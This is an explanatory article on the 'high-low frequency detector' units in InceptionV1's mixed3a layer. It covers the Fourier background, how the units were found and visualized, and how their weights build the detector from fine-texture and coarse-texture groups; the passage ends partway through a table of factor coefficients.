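# High-low frequency detectors and frequency sensitivity in image classifiers

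## Spatial frequency and the units of a convolutional network

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article about the inner workings of one classifier, describes a family of units in the network's early layers that fire where fine detail on one side meets smooth or blurred content on the other. In a close-up of a hummingbird, for example, the tiny feathers of the head may be in sharp focus while the garden behind is a green blur. The article includes such feathers among the examples that strongly activate these units.

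Researchers have asked two kinds of questions about pictures like this. Some ask how the units detect the border between feathers and blur, and whether the network uses them to find where the bird ends. Others ask how far the whole classifier's answer, "hummingbird", depends on the fine detail of the feathers, and whether that dependence explains why classifiers fail on noisy or deliberately altered images. The claim that the units account for this dependence needs its own evidence, even though both involve fine detail. All of this work relies on a measure of how fine a detail is, which comes from Fourier analysis.

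### Frequency, wavelength and octaves

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency and smooth shading has a low one. The simplest image with a single frequency is a grating, a set of stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a cosine wave. Its frequency in cycles per image (cpi) is the number of full light-dark repetitions across the image's width, and its wavelength is the width in pixels divided by that number.

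The same frequency in cpi can describe quite different patterns, depending on how many pixels the image has. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for networks trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, 16 cpi is a fairly coarse pattern with a wavelength of 14 pixels. In an image 32 pixels wide, the size used in the small benchmark CIFAR-10, the wavelength is 2 pixels, one light and one dark, which is the shortest possible. The highest frequency an image can represent, half its width in pixels, is called the Nyquist frequency. It is 112 cpi for the larger image and 16 cpi for the smaller.

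Frequencies are often easier to compare as ratios. An octave is a doubling, so the steps from 2 to 4 cpi and from 28 to 56 cpi are both one octave. In general, a frequency f₂ is log₂(f₂/f₁) octaves above a lower frequency f₁. If a photographer steps back to twice the distance, the frequency of every texture on the bird doubles in cpi, so it rises by one octave.

### The Fourier transform

Real photographs contain many frequencies at once. The Fourier transform separates them: it rewrites an image as a weighted sum of sinusoidal waves, as Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, put it. For a square image of N by N pixels with brightness f(x, y), the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is

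F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/N)

where both sums run from 0 to N − 1 and i is the square root of −1. The whole numbers u and v count the cycles across the width and down the height. To get F(8, 0), for example, one multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by a grating of eight vertical stripes and adds up the results. If the image contains a ripple with that spacing, the products reinforce each other and the total is large. If it does not, light and dark stripes mostly cancel. The complex exponential bundles a cosine grating with a sine grating, so the sum catches the ripple wherever its crests happen to fall. A wave with both u and v different from zero runs diagonally, and its frequency is √(u² + v²) cpi. Colour images have three such transforms, one for each colour channel.

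The inverse transform adds the waves together again:

f(x, y) = (1/N²) Σᵤ Σᵥ F(u, v) · e^(2πi(ux + vy)/N)

This recovers the image exactly. Fleet and Jepson describe the operation as a change of basis, meaning the coefficients carry the same information as the pixels, expressed in different coordinates.

Each F(u, v) is a complex number. Its amplitude, |F(u, v)|, gives the strength of the wave, and its phase, or angle, gives the position of the crests. Pictures of a spectrum usually show only the amplitudes, with zero frequency at the centre. The centre point represents the average brightness, and distance from it represents frequency. Brayer's *Introduction to Fourier Transforms for Image Processing* illustrates this with pure cosine images of 8 and 32 cycles. Each produces a pair of dots symmetric about the centre, and the dots for 32 cycles lie further out. There are two dots because (u,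 v) and (−u, −v) describe the same stripes, so their amplitudes are equal in any ordinary image.

Because of that symmetry, rotating the hummingbird photograph by 180 degrees moves the bird from the left side to the right but changes only the phases, not the amplitudes. A chart of amplitudes can therefore show how much fine detail a photograph contains, but not which side the detail is on. Phase also carries most of what makes a scene recognisable. An exercise in *Image signal processing for machine vision series* swaps amplitudes and phases between two pictures, and the features that come with the phases dominate the results. To respond to sharp feathers on the left and blur on the right, a unit has to work on a small part of the image and treat the sides of that part differently.

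### Filtering

Once an image is represented as waves, a filter can remove some of them. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and sets the rest to zero before the inverse transform, while a high-pass filter keeps the high ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, use square filters. Their low-pass filter of bandwidth B keeps a square of width B around the lowest frequency, and their high-pass filter keeps a square of the same width around the highest. On a 32-pixel image, a low-pass bandwidth of 15 preserves waves with up to 7 cycles in each direction. A smaller B removes more frequencies with either filter.

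Strong low-pass filtering would reduce the hummingbird to a few blurred patches of colour. High-pass filtering would keep the barbs of the feathers and thin traces of the outline but remove the overall brightness. High-pass images are so faint that Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to make them visible in print. An out-of-focus lens also acts as a low-pass filter, but it weakens high frequencies gradually instead of cutting them off at a limit. In the hummingbird photograph, it has blurred the background but not the bird.

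### The spectrum of natural images

Photographs of natural scenes have larger amplitudes at low spatial frequencies than at high ones. For *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) photographed six scenes in England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads, and digitised them at 256 by 256 pixels. In all six, amplitude was roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. Power, or energy, is the square of amplitude, so it was roughly proportional to 1/f².

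Six images are a small sample, and Field warned that it might be biased. But there is more evidence for the pattern than those images. *On Advances in Statistical Modeling of Natural Images* credits television engineers of the 1950s with first observing it, and adds that the exponent varies somewhat with the type of image. Field expected exceptions, such as images of a field of grass or the night sky.

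There is a reason to expect something near 1/f² on average. If scenes have no preferred scale, so that stepping closer or further away leaves the statistics alone, every octave should hold the same energy. A 1/f² law gives just that. The number of distinct waves with a frequency near f grows in proportion to f, since they lie on a ring of circumference 2πf in the spectrum. With power k/f², where k is a constant, the energy between f and 2f is

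∫ (k/f²) · 2πf df = 2πk · ln 2

and f has dropped out of the answer.

Equal energy in each octave is consistent with the usual statement that natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies, because the high octaves spread the same energy over far more waves. If a 224-pixel image followed the 1/f² law exactly, the top octave, from 56 to 112 cpi, would contain three quarters of all the waves up to the Nyquist frequency but only about a seventh of the energy, excluding the image's average brightness. The waves below 14 cpi would make up less than 2% of the total and hold more than half of that energy.

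Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so "high frequency" often means high in comparison with natural images. Yin and colleagues explicitly use the term in this relative sense. They treat Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel, as a high-frequency disturbance even though its expected power is the same at every frequency.

### Units, weights and receptive fields

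A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers. Each layer consists of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers produced by applying one learned pattern test at every position. The word "unit" here means one such channel; much of the literature calls it a neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on reading algorithms out of a network's weights, describe the arithmetic: a unit takes a weighted sum of the units in the previous layer and then applies a rectifier, which replaces negative results with zero. Written out for one position, with steps between positions left aside, the activation is

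a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(k, i, j) · h(k, x + i, y + j))

Here h(k, ·, ·) is channel k of the previous layer, i and j are small offsets from the position, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights w. Activity at an offset excites the unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

A unit with three weights in a row, −1, 0 and +1, acts as a simple edge detector. Its weighted sum is 0.7 over pixels of brightness 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, so it activates. The sum is zero over an even surface. The sum is −0.7 over the mirrored edge (0.9, 0.2 and 0.2), and the rectifier turns this into zero, so the unit responds only to an edge that is brighter on the right. A second unit with the opposite weights would respond to the reversed edge, and a later unit that adds the two outputs would respond to either.

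The receptive field of a unit is the region of the original image that can influence its value at one position. It grows from layer to layer because each unit takes input from several neighbouring positions in the previous layer, each with its own receptive field. Pixels near the edge of the field usually influence the unit less than those in the middle because fewer paths connect them to it, so the effective receptive field can be smaller than the nominal one.

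### The early layers of InceptionV1

Most of the detailed work on high-low frequency detectors concerns InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network, which set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet recognition challenge. Its input is 224 by 224 pixels. Interpretability researchers call its first five layers conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b.

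The receptive fields can be calculated from the window sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list. A unit in conv2d0 covers 7 by 7 pixels, and neighbouring positions are 2 pixels apart. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which widens the field to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels and doubles the spacing to 4. The 1 by 1 convolution in conv2d1 adds no width, and the 3 by 3 convolution in conv2d2 widens the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. A second pooling step widens it to 27 pixels and doubles the spacing to 8, so a 3 by 3 convolution in mixed3a covers 27 + 2 × 8 = 43 pixels.

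| Layer | Convolution | Units | Receptive field, in pixels | Lowest frequency with a full cycle inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 7 | 32 cpi |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 11 | about 20 cpi |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 19 | about 12 cpi |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 in parallel | 256 | 43 for a 3×3 unit | about 5 cpi |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 in parallel | 480 | up to 91 | about 2.5 cpi |

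The last column is the image width divided by the receptive field width. If a wave has fewer cycles across the image than this number, less than one cycle fits in the receptive field, so the unit receives only a gradient or an even tone. For an early unit, "low frequency" therefore means low relative to the size of its receptive field.

Most units in conv2d0 are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which are small gratings that fade towards their edges. Field explains that Gabor functions are appealing for describing cells in the visual cortex because they are fairly well localised in both position and frequency. A single pixel has an exact position but a spread of frequencies, while a Fourier wave has an exact frequency but extends over the whole image. Units in conv2d1 combine Gabor filters with opposite weights, much as in the toy case above, and so respond to an edge regardless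 of which side is dark. Detectors for lines, tiny curves and textures of varying fineness appear in conv2d2.

The high-low frequency detectors are in mixed3a, alongside larger curve detectors. This layer runs several convolutions in parallel and stacks their outputs. On the 3 by 3 path, a 1 by 1 convolution first compresses the 192 units of conv2d2 into 96 channels, and a 3 by 3 convolution then builds 128 units from them. In mixed3b, object boundary detectors combine several kinds of cues to find where an object ends.

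### Visualizing units and disturbing images

Feature visualization is a way to find out what makes a unit fire. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation, with the network's weights held fixed. Since each change is made to increase the activation, the resulting picture is evidence of what causes the unit to fire. However, as *Feature Visualization* points out, the method usually produces one extreme example, and the unit may respond to other things as well.

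Researchers studying whole classifiers more often disturb the input and count the errors. A corruption is a degradation that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as noise, blur, fog or lowered contrast. Researchers can study its frequencies by subtracting the original image from the corrupted one and taking the Fourier transform of the difference. To make a Fourier heat map, they instead start with the frequency, adding waves of one frequency at a time to the images and charting the classifier's error rate for each.

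An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a particular classifier fail. Usually, an attacker sets a limit ε on the size of the change δ, then searches within that limit for the δ that most increases the classifier's loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. In adversarial training, the program computes new perturbations against the current network, then adjusts the weights to make the network label the perturbed images correctly. Standard training uses images without added noise or adversarial perturbations.

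## What a high-low frequency detector responds to

A high-low frequency detector fires when one side of its receptive field contains high-frequency detail and the other contains low-frequency content. Each unit responds to one direction of change, so a unit that fires for sharp feathers on the left and a blurred garden on the right should barely fire for the mirror image. A unit's polarity is the side where the high-frequency detail must be for it to fire.

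Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah described these units in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* in January 2021. They found fifteen of them in mixed3a, about 6% of the layer, while going through InceptionV1's early layers systematically, and had not expected them. Curve detectors are easier to predict, since biologists already knew of similar cells in animals and it is easy to imagine how a network could build a curve from short edges. Olah and colleagues had mentioned the high-low units briefly in *Zoom In* ten months earlier, and said they had found them confusing at first.

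Entezari and Bair (2019) had already seen something similar in AlexNet, an older image classifier. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, they searched it for units resembling the blur-preferring neurons of macaque monkeys. They inspected all 256 units of its second convolutional layer by eye and judged that 36 responded mainly to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions, and that another 16 did so as a secondary preference.

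### Visualizations and photographs

Schubert and colleagues first made feature visualizations of the units. Each picture has a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other, which is evidence that this contrast causes the units to fire. Photographs alone can't establish this. If every photograph that excites a unit contains a bird's head, the unit might be responding to the feathers against the blurred background, or to the eye or the beak.

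A single visualization per unit could miss a second kind of stimulus. To look for one, the researchers added a diversity term, which makes the program optimise a batch of images together and rewards differences between them. In general form, it maximises

Σₖ a(xₖ) + λ · D(x₁, …, xₙ)

where a(xₖ) is the unit's activation on image k, D measures how different the images' activation patterns are, and λ sets how much variety counts. If a unit responds about equally to two unrelated things, some images in the batch should develop into one and some into the other. For unit 136 of mixed3a, every image kept the frequency contrast. Other patterns did appear along the boundary, but Schubert and colleagues think these probably lie outside the effective receptive field.

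In the visualizations, the high-frequency side appears only in greens and magentas. The researchers suspect that some of the lower-layer units feeding the detectors respond slightly to bright versions of these colours, so the detectors may also have a mild colour preference that isn't part of their definition.

The second kind of evidence comes from photographs. The researchers searched ImageNet's training images for the patches that activated unit 136 most and cropped them out. Many crops show a finely textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone, a hummingbird's head feathers, or the small rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The photographs are a check on the visualizations, which are artificial images and could be misread. They also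 include examples that nobody would have thought to draw.

### Synthetic images and tuning curves

Photographs differ in too many ways at once to show which property a detector responds to. Neuroscientists address this problem with tuning curves, which plot a cell's response as one property of the stimulus changes. Schubert and colleagues made tuning curves for high-low frequency detectors using synthetic images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other.

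The researchers varied the orientation θ, which is the angle by which they rotated the whole image, and the ratio r between the two frequencies. At r = 4, the sharp side is two octaves above the smooth side, and at r = 1 there is no contrast in frequency. They varied r because they didn't know in advance how large the difference had to be for a detector to respond, and to check whether a preference for one orientation resulted only from the particular frequencies they had chosen.

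The function a(θ, r) describes the results for each unit. Every unit clearly responded most strongly over a limited range of θ, and together the family's ranges covered 360 degrees. Rotating the stimulus by 180° swaps its sharp and smooth sides, so a unit with a definite polarity should have a low a(θ + 180°, r) wherever a(θ, r) is high.

The two-sided design is important because increasing the blur of a whole shape can raise the response from one half of a blur-contrast boundary unit's receptive field and lower it from the other, so the two effects may cancel. Entezari and Bair began with 362 simple shapes, each blurred uniformly at seven levels. In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, only one blur-contrast boundary unit met their strict criterion for blur selectivity. They found most of that layer's boundary units only by looking at the photographs that excited them.

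Researchers call a family like this rotationally equivariant. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, give the standard definition,

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is an image, g is a rotation and f(x) is the list of the family's activations. On the left side of the equation g rotates the image, and on the right it reorders the list, moving activation from one unit to another with a different preferred orientation. In a real network the equation holds only approximately, and some families are missing rotated copies. Fifteen evenly spaced units would be 24 degrees apart, but the equation doesn't guarantee that a trained network will space them evenly.

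Some families of detectors repeat after less than a full turn. A line looks the same after a half-turn, so line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees, and certain hatched-texture units repeat after 90. High-low frequency detectors need to cover all 360 degrees because they respond differently to feathers on the left and feathers on the right. The family therefore preserves information about which side has the high frequencies, which Fourier amplitudes discard.

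The tuning curves describe responses only to this kind of synthetic image. A unit that also fired for something else, such as a green spot on a grey surface, could produce the same curves.

### Edges, textures and object boundaries

A brightness edge unit compares how light the two sides of a boundary are. Suppose that in a row of eight pixels, the left four have brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, and the right four are all 0.5. Both halves average 0.5, so an edge unit that subtracts one average from the other outputs 0. But neighbouring pixels differ by 0.6 in the left half and not at all in the right half, and a high-low frequency detector responds to this kind of difference. Vision scientists call such a boundary second-order because the two sides have the same average brightness.

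Texture units also differ from high-low frequency detectors. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, describe a unit in another classifier, VGG-19, that responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. Its response depends on the spacing of the grid lines but not on their position or orientation. They call units with this kind of invariance texture detectors. A high-low frequency detector may respond similarly when the exact pattern of the feathers changes, but its response depends strongly on which side they are on.

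*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a catalogue of the network's early units, describes a handful of units in conv2d2 that respond to different textures on different sides of their receptive field. Such a unit could respond to wool on one side and gravel on the other even if both were equally fine. A high-low frequency detector, by definition, requires the two sides to differ in frequency.

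Object boundary detectors in mixed3b, one layer later, use edges, colour changes and the outputs of high-low frequency detectors as cues. The two kinds of unit often fire in the same place, but Schubert and colleagues treat them as distinct because high-low frequency detectors also fire at frequency changes that are not at object boundaries.

An experiment on another network offers some support for this distinction. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) collected images that strongly excited InceptionV1's high-low units and others that excited 57 boundary or curve units in a later layer, mixed4b. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to distinguish the two sets using activity from a different classifier, ResNet-18. The probes were about 75–90% accurate, depending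 on the layer, which suggests the high-low images contain something beyond an ordinary boundary. But the test used only 20 images, so each one changes the accuracy by five percentage points, and the two sets may also have differed in ways unrelated to frequency.

### Hard cases

The definition implies how the unit should respond to images that fall between these categories. In the table, "reported" means Schubert and colleagues observed the unit firing strongly, and "reasoned" means the answer follows from the definition. Each case assumes the image has the right orientation for the unit.

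| Image in the receptive field | Expected response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp feathers beside a blurred garden | Strong | Reported |
| Brushed metal beside the MP3 player's shiny screen | Strong | Reported |
| Watermark text beside a smoother area | Strong | Reported |
| Fine texture beside a completely blank area | Probably strong | Reasoned |
| One fine texture across the whole field | Little or none | Reasoned |
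| Two different textures of equal frequency | Little or none | Reasoned |
| A brightness edge between two smooth regions | Little or none | Reasoned |

The MP3 player is a slightly ambiguous counterexample to the idea that these units detect object boundaries. Its metal and screen belong to one object, but someone could reasonably count them as two parts with a boundary between them. The watermark is a better counterexample because its letters are not part of the photographed scene, so the place where they stop is not the edge of anything in it.

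Blank areas make it unclear whether the unit needs low-frequency content or only an absence of fine detail. Entezari and Bair found that the patches that most excited one blur-contrast boundary unit in AlexNet had either a blurred or a blank region opposite the texture. Discussing a different unit, they remark that blur and blankness are hard to distinguish. The MP3 player's screen may be a similar case, since it is smooth but not out of focus.

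One way to test the definition would be to show a unit two different textures of equal frequency, such as vertical stripes beside equally fine horizontal stripes. If the unit fired strongly, it would be detecting changes of texture in general, and "high-low frequency detector" would be too narrow a name. The tuning experiment comes close to this test as r approaches 1, but the two sides then become alike in every respect, not only in frequency.

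A sharp brightness edge contains waves of every frequency, with amplitudes that fall off as 1/f. If the edge lies exactly in the middle of the receptive field, its high-frequency content is balanced between the two sides. If it lies slightly towards the side where the unit detects high frequencies, more of that content falls on that side, so a weak response would be compatible with the definition. Brightness could also affect the response directly. One of the AlexNet units responded most to patches that went from light to dark across the boundary, and was most suppressed by patches that went from dark to light.

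### Weak responses and mixed units

The visualizations and photographs show what activates the units most strongly, and images that activate them slightly less may look different. Konz and colleagues found that they had to use only the top 0.001% of ImageNet images for these units to get clear examples of high-low frequency contrast. This gave them about 180 training examples, or a dozen per unit if all fifteen contributed equally.

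Other networks have the same problem. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces a method for describing units automatically, finds that its descriptions fit the top 0.1% of images well, but that many images in the top 1% and 5% are only loosely related to them. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) shows a case in which a model's known bias is visible in mid-range examples but not in the top ones.

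Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran a fuller test in *Curve Detectors*. They sampled images from the whole activation range of one curve unit in mixed3b, and Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. When the unit fired strongly, the image reliably contained a curve. But the unit fired in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. To measure how much each activation level a matters, the researchers multiplied it by its probability density, giving a · p(a). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's output. Some of the remainder came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

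Schubert and colleagues did not make a comparable count for the high-low units, so the share of their output that comes from real frequency contrasts is unknown. Holding this against them too strongly would be unfair, because Distill, the online journal that published both articles, asked readers to treat the whole series as "early stage exploratory research".

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical version of the worry about weak responses. It proves that knowing the images with the highest and lowest activations, and the activations themselves, does not tell you how a general neural-network unit responds to anything else. Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations gives an error of at most half the range, and no other rule based on those extremes can guarantee a smaller one. The theorem concerns the worst case, for someone who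 knows little else about the unit. Tuning curves and the weights provide information about the responses in between.

The same researchers found that visualizations of InceptionV1's final-layer units activate the first two thirds of the network quite differently than natural images do. This is less worrying for mixed3a, whose visualizations pass through only a few layers. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another possible failure, suggested by Ferenc Huszár, in which optimization may produce a plain grey square for a unit that responds to images of noise. The photographs are some evidence against this failure for unit 136, since the crops that excite it show the same contrast as its visualizations.

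A unit may also carry more than one feature. Olah and colleagues describe one in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such mixtures with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the space of the layer's units, and only a few of the strengths fᵢ(x) should be above zero for a given input. Unit 376 of mixed3b appeared to split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Schubert and colleagues use this same unit as an example of an object boundary detector that takes input from high-low units. Gorton concentrated on curve detectors, so the result is a reason to check the fifteen high-low units for mixtures rather than evidence that they are mixed.

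Schubert and colleagues respond to this concern by saying they are "reasonably confident" that if the units were sensitive to other patterns, signs of them would have appeared in the diversity visualizations. The absence of such signs is good evidence against a second stimulus that excites the unit about as strongly as the first. It is much weaker evidence against one that produces, say, a fifth of the maximum activation, because the program still optimizes for high activation and may never produce such an image. Cadena and colleagues found that earlier ways of making several images per unit, which relied on different starting points or random sampling, underestimated the variety of images that strongly activate even low-level units. The diversity term is a different method, so their finding doesn't show that it fails in the same way.

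Olah and colleagues accept that curve detectors might also respond to a second stimulus that is rare or causes weaker firing. This possibility seems to apply to high-low frequency detectors too. How much such responses matter depends on the next layer. A weighted sum can add many weak activations into a large one, while max pooling passes on only the largest in each neighbourhood, and mixed3b has branches of both kinds.

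## How the network's weights build the detector

A unit that compares average brightness misses the border between fine and coarse stripes when their averages are equal. In general, no other weighted sum of pixels can detect the border reliably either. If a filter's weights match the fine stripes on its left side, positive where the stripes are light and negative where they are dark, its response is large and positive. Shifting the stripes sideways by half a wavelength swaps light and dark, so the response becomes equally large but negative. The barbs of a hummingbird's feathers can fall in either position, so the filter's responses to them cancel over many photographs.

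Malik and Perona (1990), in *Preattentive texture discrimination with early vision mechanisms*, make the argument in general form for human vision. If two textures have the same average brightness, any linear filter's average response to them is also the same. Yet people can tell many such textures apart at a glance, so some step in vision must be non-linear. In their model, filters respond to the image, rectifiers separate the positive responses from the negative ones, and wider filters compare neighbouring regions. The model also suppresses weak responses near strong ones. It needs this step to distinguish pairs such as bright bars beside dark bars, where the rectified responses of any one filter still have equal averages, but usually not to distinguish textures of different frequency.

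### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration, not weights from InceptionV1. A row of sixteen pixels alternates quickly in its left half and slowly in its right half:

0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8

The wavelength is 2 pixels on the left and 4 on the right, a difference of one octave. Both halves have an average brightness of 0.5. The high-frequency filter has the weights ¼ · (1, −1, 1, −1), and the low-frequency filter has ¼ · (1, 1, −1, −1). At the first position on the left, the high-frequency filter gives (0.2 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.8)/4 = −0.3, and one pixel further along it gives +0.3. The table shows four neighbouring positions in each half.

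| Step | Left half (fast) | Right half (slow) |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency filter | −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average before rectification | 0 | 0 |
| After rectification | 0, 0.3, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average after rectification | 0.15 | 0 |
| Low-frequency filter | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0 |
| Average before rectification | 0 | 0 |
| After rectification | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0 |
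| Average after rectification | 0 | 0.075 |

Before rectification every average is zero, so a comparison of the two halves finds no difference. After rectification, the averages measure how much fine or coarse pattern each half contains, regardless of where the stripes fall. Let H be the average for the high-frequency filter and L the average for the low-frequency filter. A unit that prefers fine detail on the left can then compute

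a = max(0, (H_left − H_right) + (L_right − L_left))

For this row, a = 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.225. The mirror image gives −0.225, which the final rectifier turns into zero. The fast pattern on both sides gives 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. An evenly dark half beside an evenly bright half also gives zero, because each filter's weights add up to zero, so neither responds inside an even area.

In this toy unit, fine stripes beside a blank area give 0.15, two thirds of the full response, so coarse content on the far side strengthens the response but isn't necessary. A constant of −0.2 inside the brackets would make it necessary, because 0.15 would no longer be enough to activate the unit. Whether a real detector responds to fine texture beside a blank area therefore depends on its constant term as well as its weights.

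In *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, DiMattina and Baker (2019) fitted a filter-rectify-filter model to people's judgements. Observers looked at two regions with the same average brightness but different contrast and reported whether the boundary between them leaned 45 degrees left or right. The researchers fixed the first set of filters in advance and fitted the weights of the comparison stage to the data. Those weights formed a step, roughly constant across each region and opposite in sign on the two sides. But when the boundaries leaned only 6 or 7 degrees from vertical, people relied on the texture close to the boundary. Comparing whole regions therefore works well for some tasks, but rectified responses can be used in other ways too.

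### Oriented or unoriented parts

In the worked example, the unit becomes sensitive to orientation only at the last step, when it subtracts one side from the other. In a network, this sensitivity could also arise earlier. Schubert and colleagues considered two hypotheses about where the detectors get their orientation.

Under the oriented-parts hypothesis, called Equivariant→Equivariant, the layer below already contains units that detect a change from fine to coarse in a particular direction, and the detectors in mixed3a copy or refine these units. InceptionV1 builds its larger curve detectors somewhat like this. Olah and colleagues show that earlier curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation.

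Under the unoriented-parts hypothesis (Invariant→Equivariant), each lower-layer unit responds to either fine or coarse texture but has no preferred direction. The detector's preferred direction comes from the arrangement of its own weights, as in the worked example.

The hypotheses predict different weights. If the parts are oriented, a detector for fine detail on the left and one for fine detail on top should depend on different lower units. A lower unit that already detects the right kind of border should have positive weights all along that border. If the parts are unoriented, all the detectors should use the same lower units. Each unit should excite the detector on one side and inhibit it on the other, with this pattern rotating from one detector to the next.

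### The weights into mixed3a 110

Reading these weights takes some preparation because the 1 by 1 convolution, often called a bottleneck, lies between conv2d2 and the detectors. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, deal with this by multiplying the two sets of weights together:

W(d, k, p) = Σₘ A(d, m, p) · B(m, k)

Here B(m, k) is the weight from conv2d2 unit k to bottleneck channel m, and A(d, m, p) is the weight from that channel, at position p in the 3 by 3 window, to detector d. If unit k feeds a channel with a weight of 0.5 and the detector gives that channel a weight of −2 on the right, this path contributes −1 there. The sum of these contributions over all 96 channels is an *expanded weight*. Voss and colleagues prefer it to the bottleneck's own weights because a channel that compresses so much information often mixes unrelated features. They usually compute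 expanded weights by taking gradients through the network, and either ignore the non-linear steps or replace each one with the closest linear step.

For the detector mixed3a 110, most of the conv2d2 units fall roughly into two groups. Units in one group excite the detector on the left and inhibit it on the right, while units in the other group do the opposite. Schubert and colleagues found the same division in the other high-low frequency detectors, with the spatial pattern rotated to match each detector's orientation. They were surprised that the groups contained the same conv2d2 units every time. One group generally responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. The unoriented-parts hypothesis predicts this result. Olah and colleagues use the circuit as their example of what is probably the simplest kind of rotational symmetry in a network's weights, where one pattern of weights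 rotates while its inputs stay the same.

Schubert and colleagues also noticed that the weights in each column tend to follow a 1-2-1 pattern. The Sobel filter, a standard edge detector in image processing, has the same pattern:

−1, 0, 1
−2, 0, 2
−1, 0, 1

A Sobel filter applied to brightness finds brightness edges. The detectors apply a similar operation to the amount of fine or coarse texture, so one could describe them as edge detectors for texture scale.

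The two sides of the comparison partly overlap. Neighbouring positions in the 3 by 3 window are 8 pixels apart in the image, so the centres of the left and right columns are 16 pixels apart. After pooling, each input from conv2d2 covers an area 27 pixels wide, so the areas that feed the two columns overlap by 11 pixels. A narrow strip of feathers in the middle of the receptive field would therefore count on both sides and partly cancel.

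### Two factors instead of 192 units

With 192 units and nine positions, a single detector has 1,728 expanded weights. To find out whether the two groups were real, and to describe them more compactly, Schubert and colleagues used a one-sided non-negative matrix factorization. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, write the general form as

X ≈ F · Gᵀ, with every entry of G at least zero

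X is the table of weights, with one column for each conv2d2 unit and one row for each position in each detector's window. F holds the spatial patterns and G holds the strength with which each conv2d2 unit belongs to each pattern. For two factors, a single weight becomes

W(d, k, p) ≈ S₁(d, p) · C₁(k) + S₂(d, p) · C₂(k), with C₁(k) ≥ 0 and C₂(k) ≥ 0

The spatial part S must allow both positive and negative values because the same texture unit excites a detector on one side and inhibits it on the other. The channel part C must be non-negative so that each factor is a group of units that act alike. Otherwise a factor could consist of some units minus others, which would be much harder to interpret.

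Ding and colleagues derive the method from k-means clustering, which assigns each column of a table to exactly one group. If G contains only ones and zeros, it records those assignments. Letting its entries take any non-negative value allows a column to belong to each group to a different degree, which makes a closer fit possible. In a small example with seven columns, the one-sided factorization recovered the same two groups as k-means. Its error was 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for a factorization with no restriction on signs, so it was easier to interpret and almost as accurate. The difference in accuracy could be larger for other tables.

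Applied to the high-low frequency detectors, the method produced one factor whose feature visualization is a generic fine texture and another whose visualization is a generic coarse one. Schubert and colleagues call them the HF-factor and the LF-factor. They repeated the analysis one layer further back, in conv2d1, and reported the five largest coefficients in each case:

| Layer | HF-factor | LF-factor |
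|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

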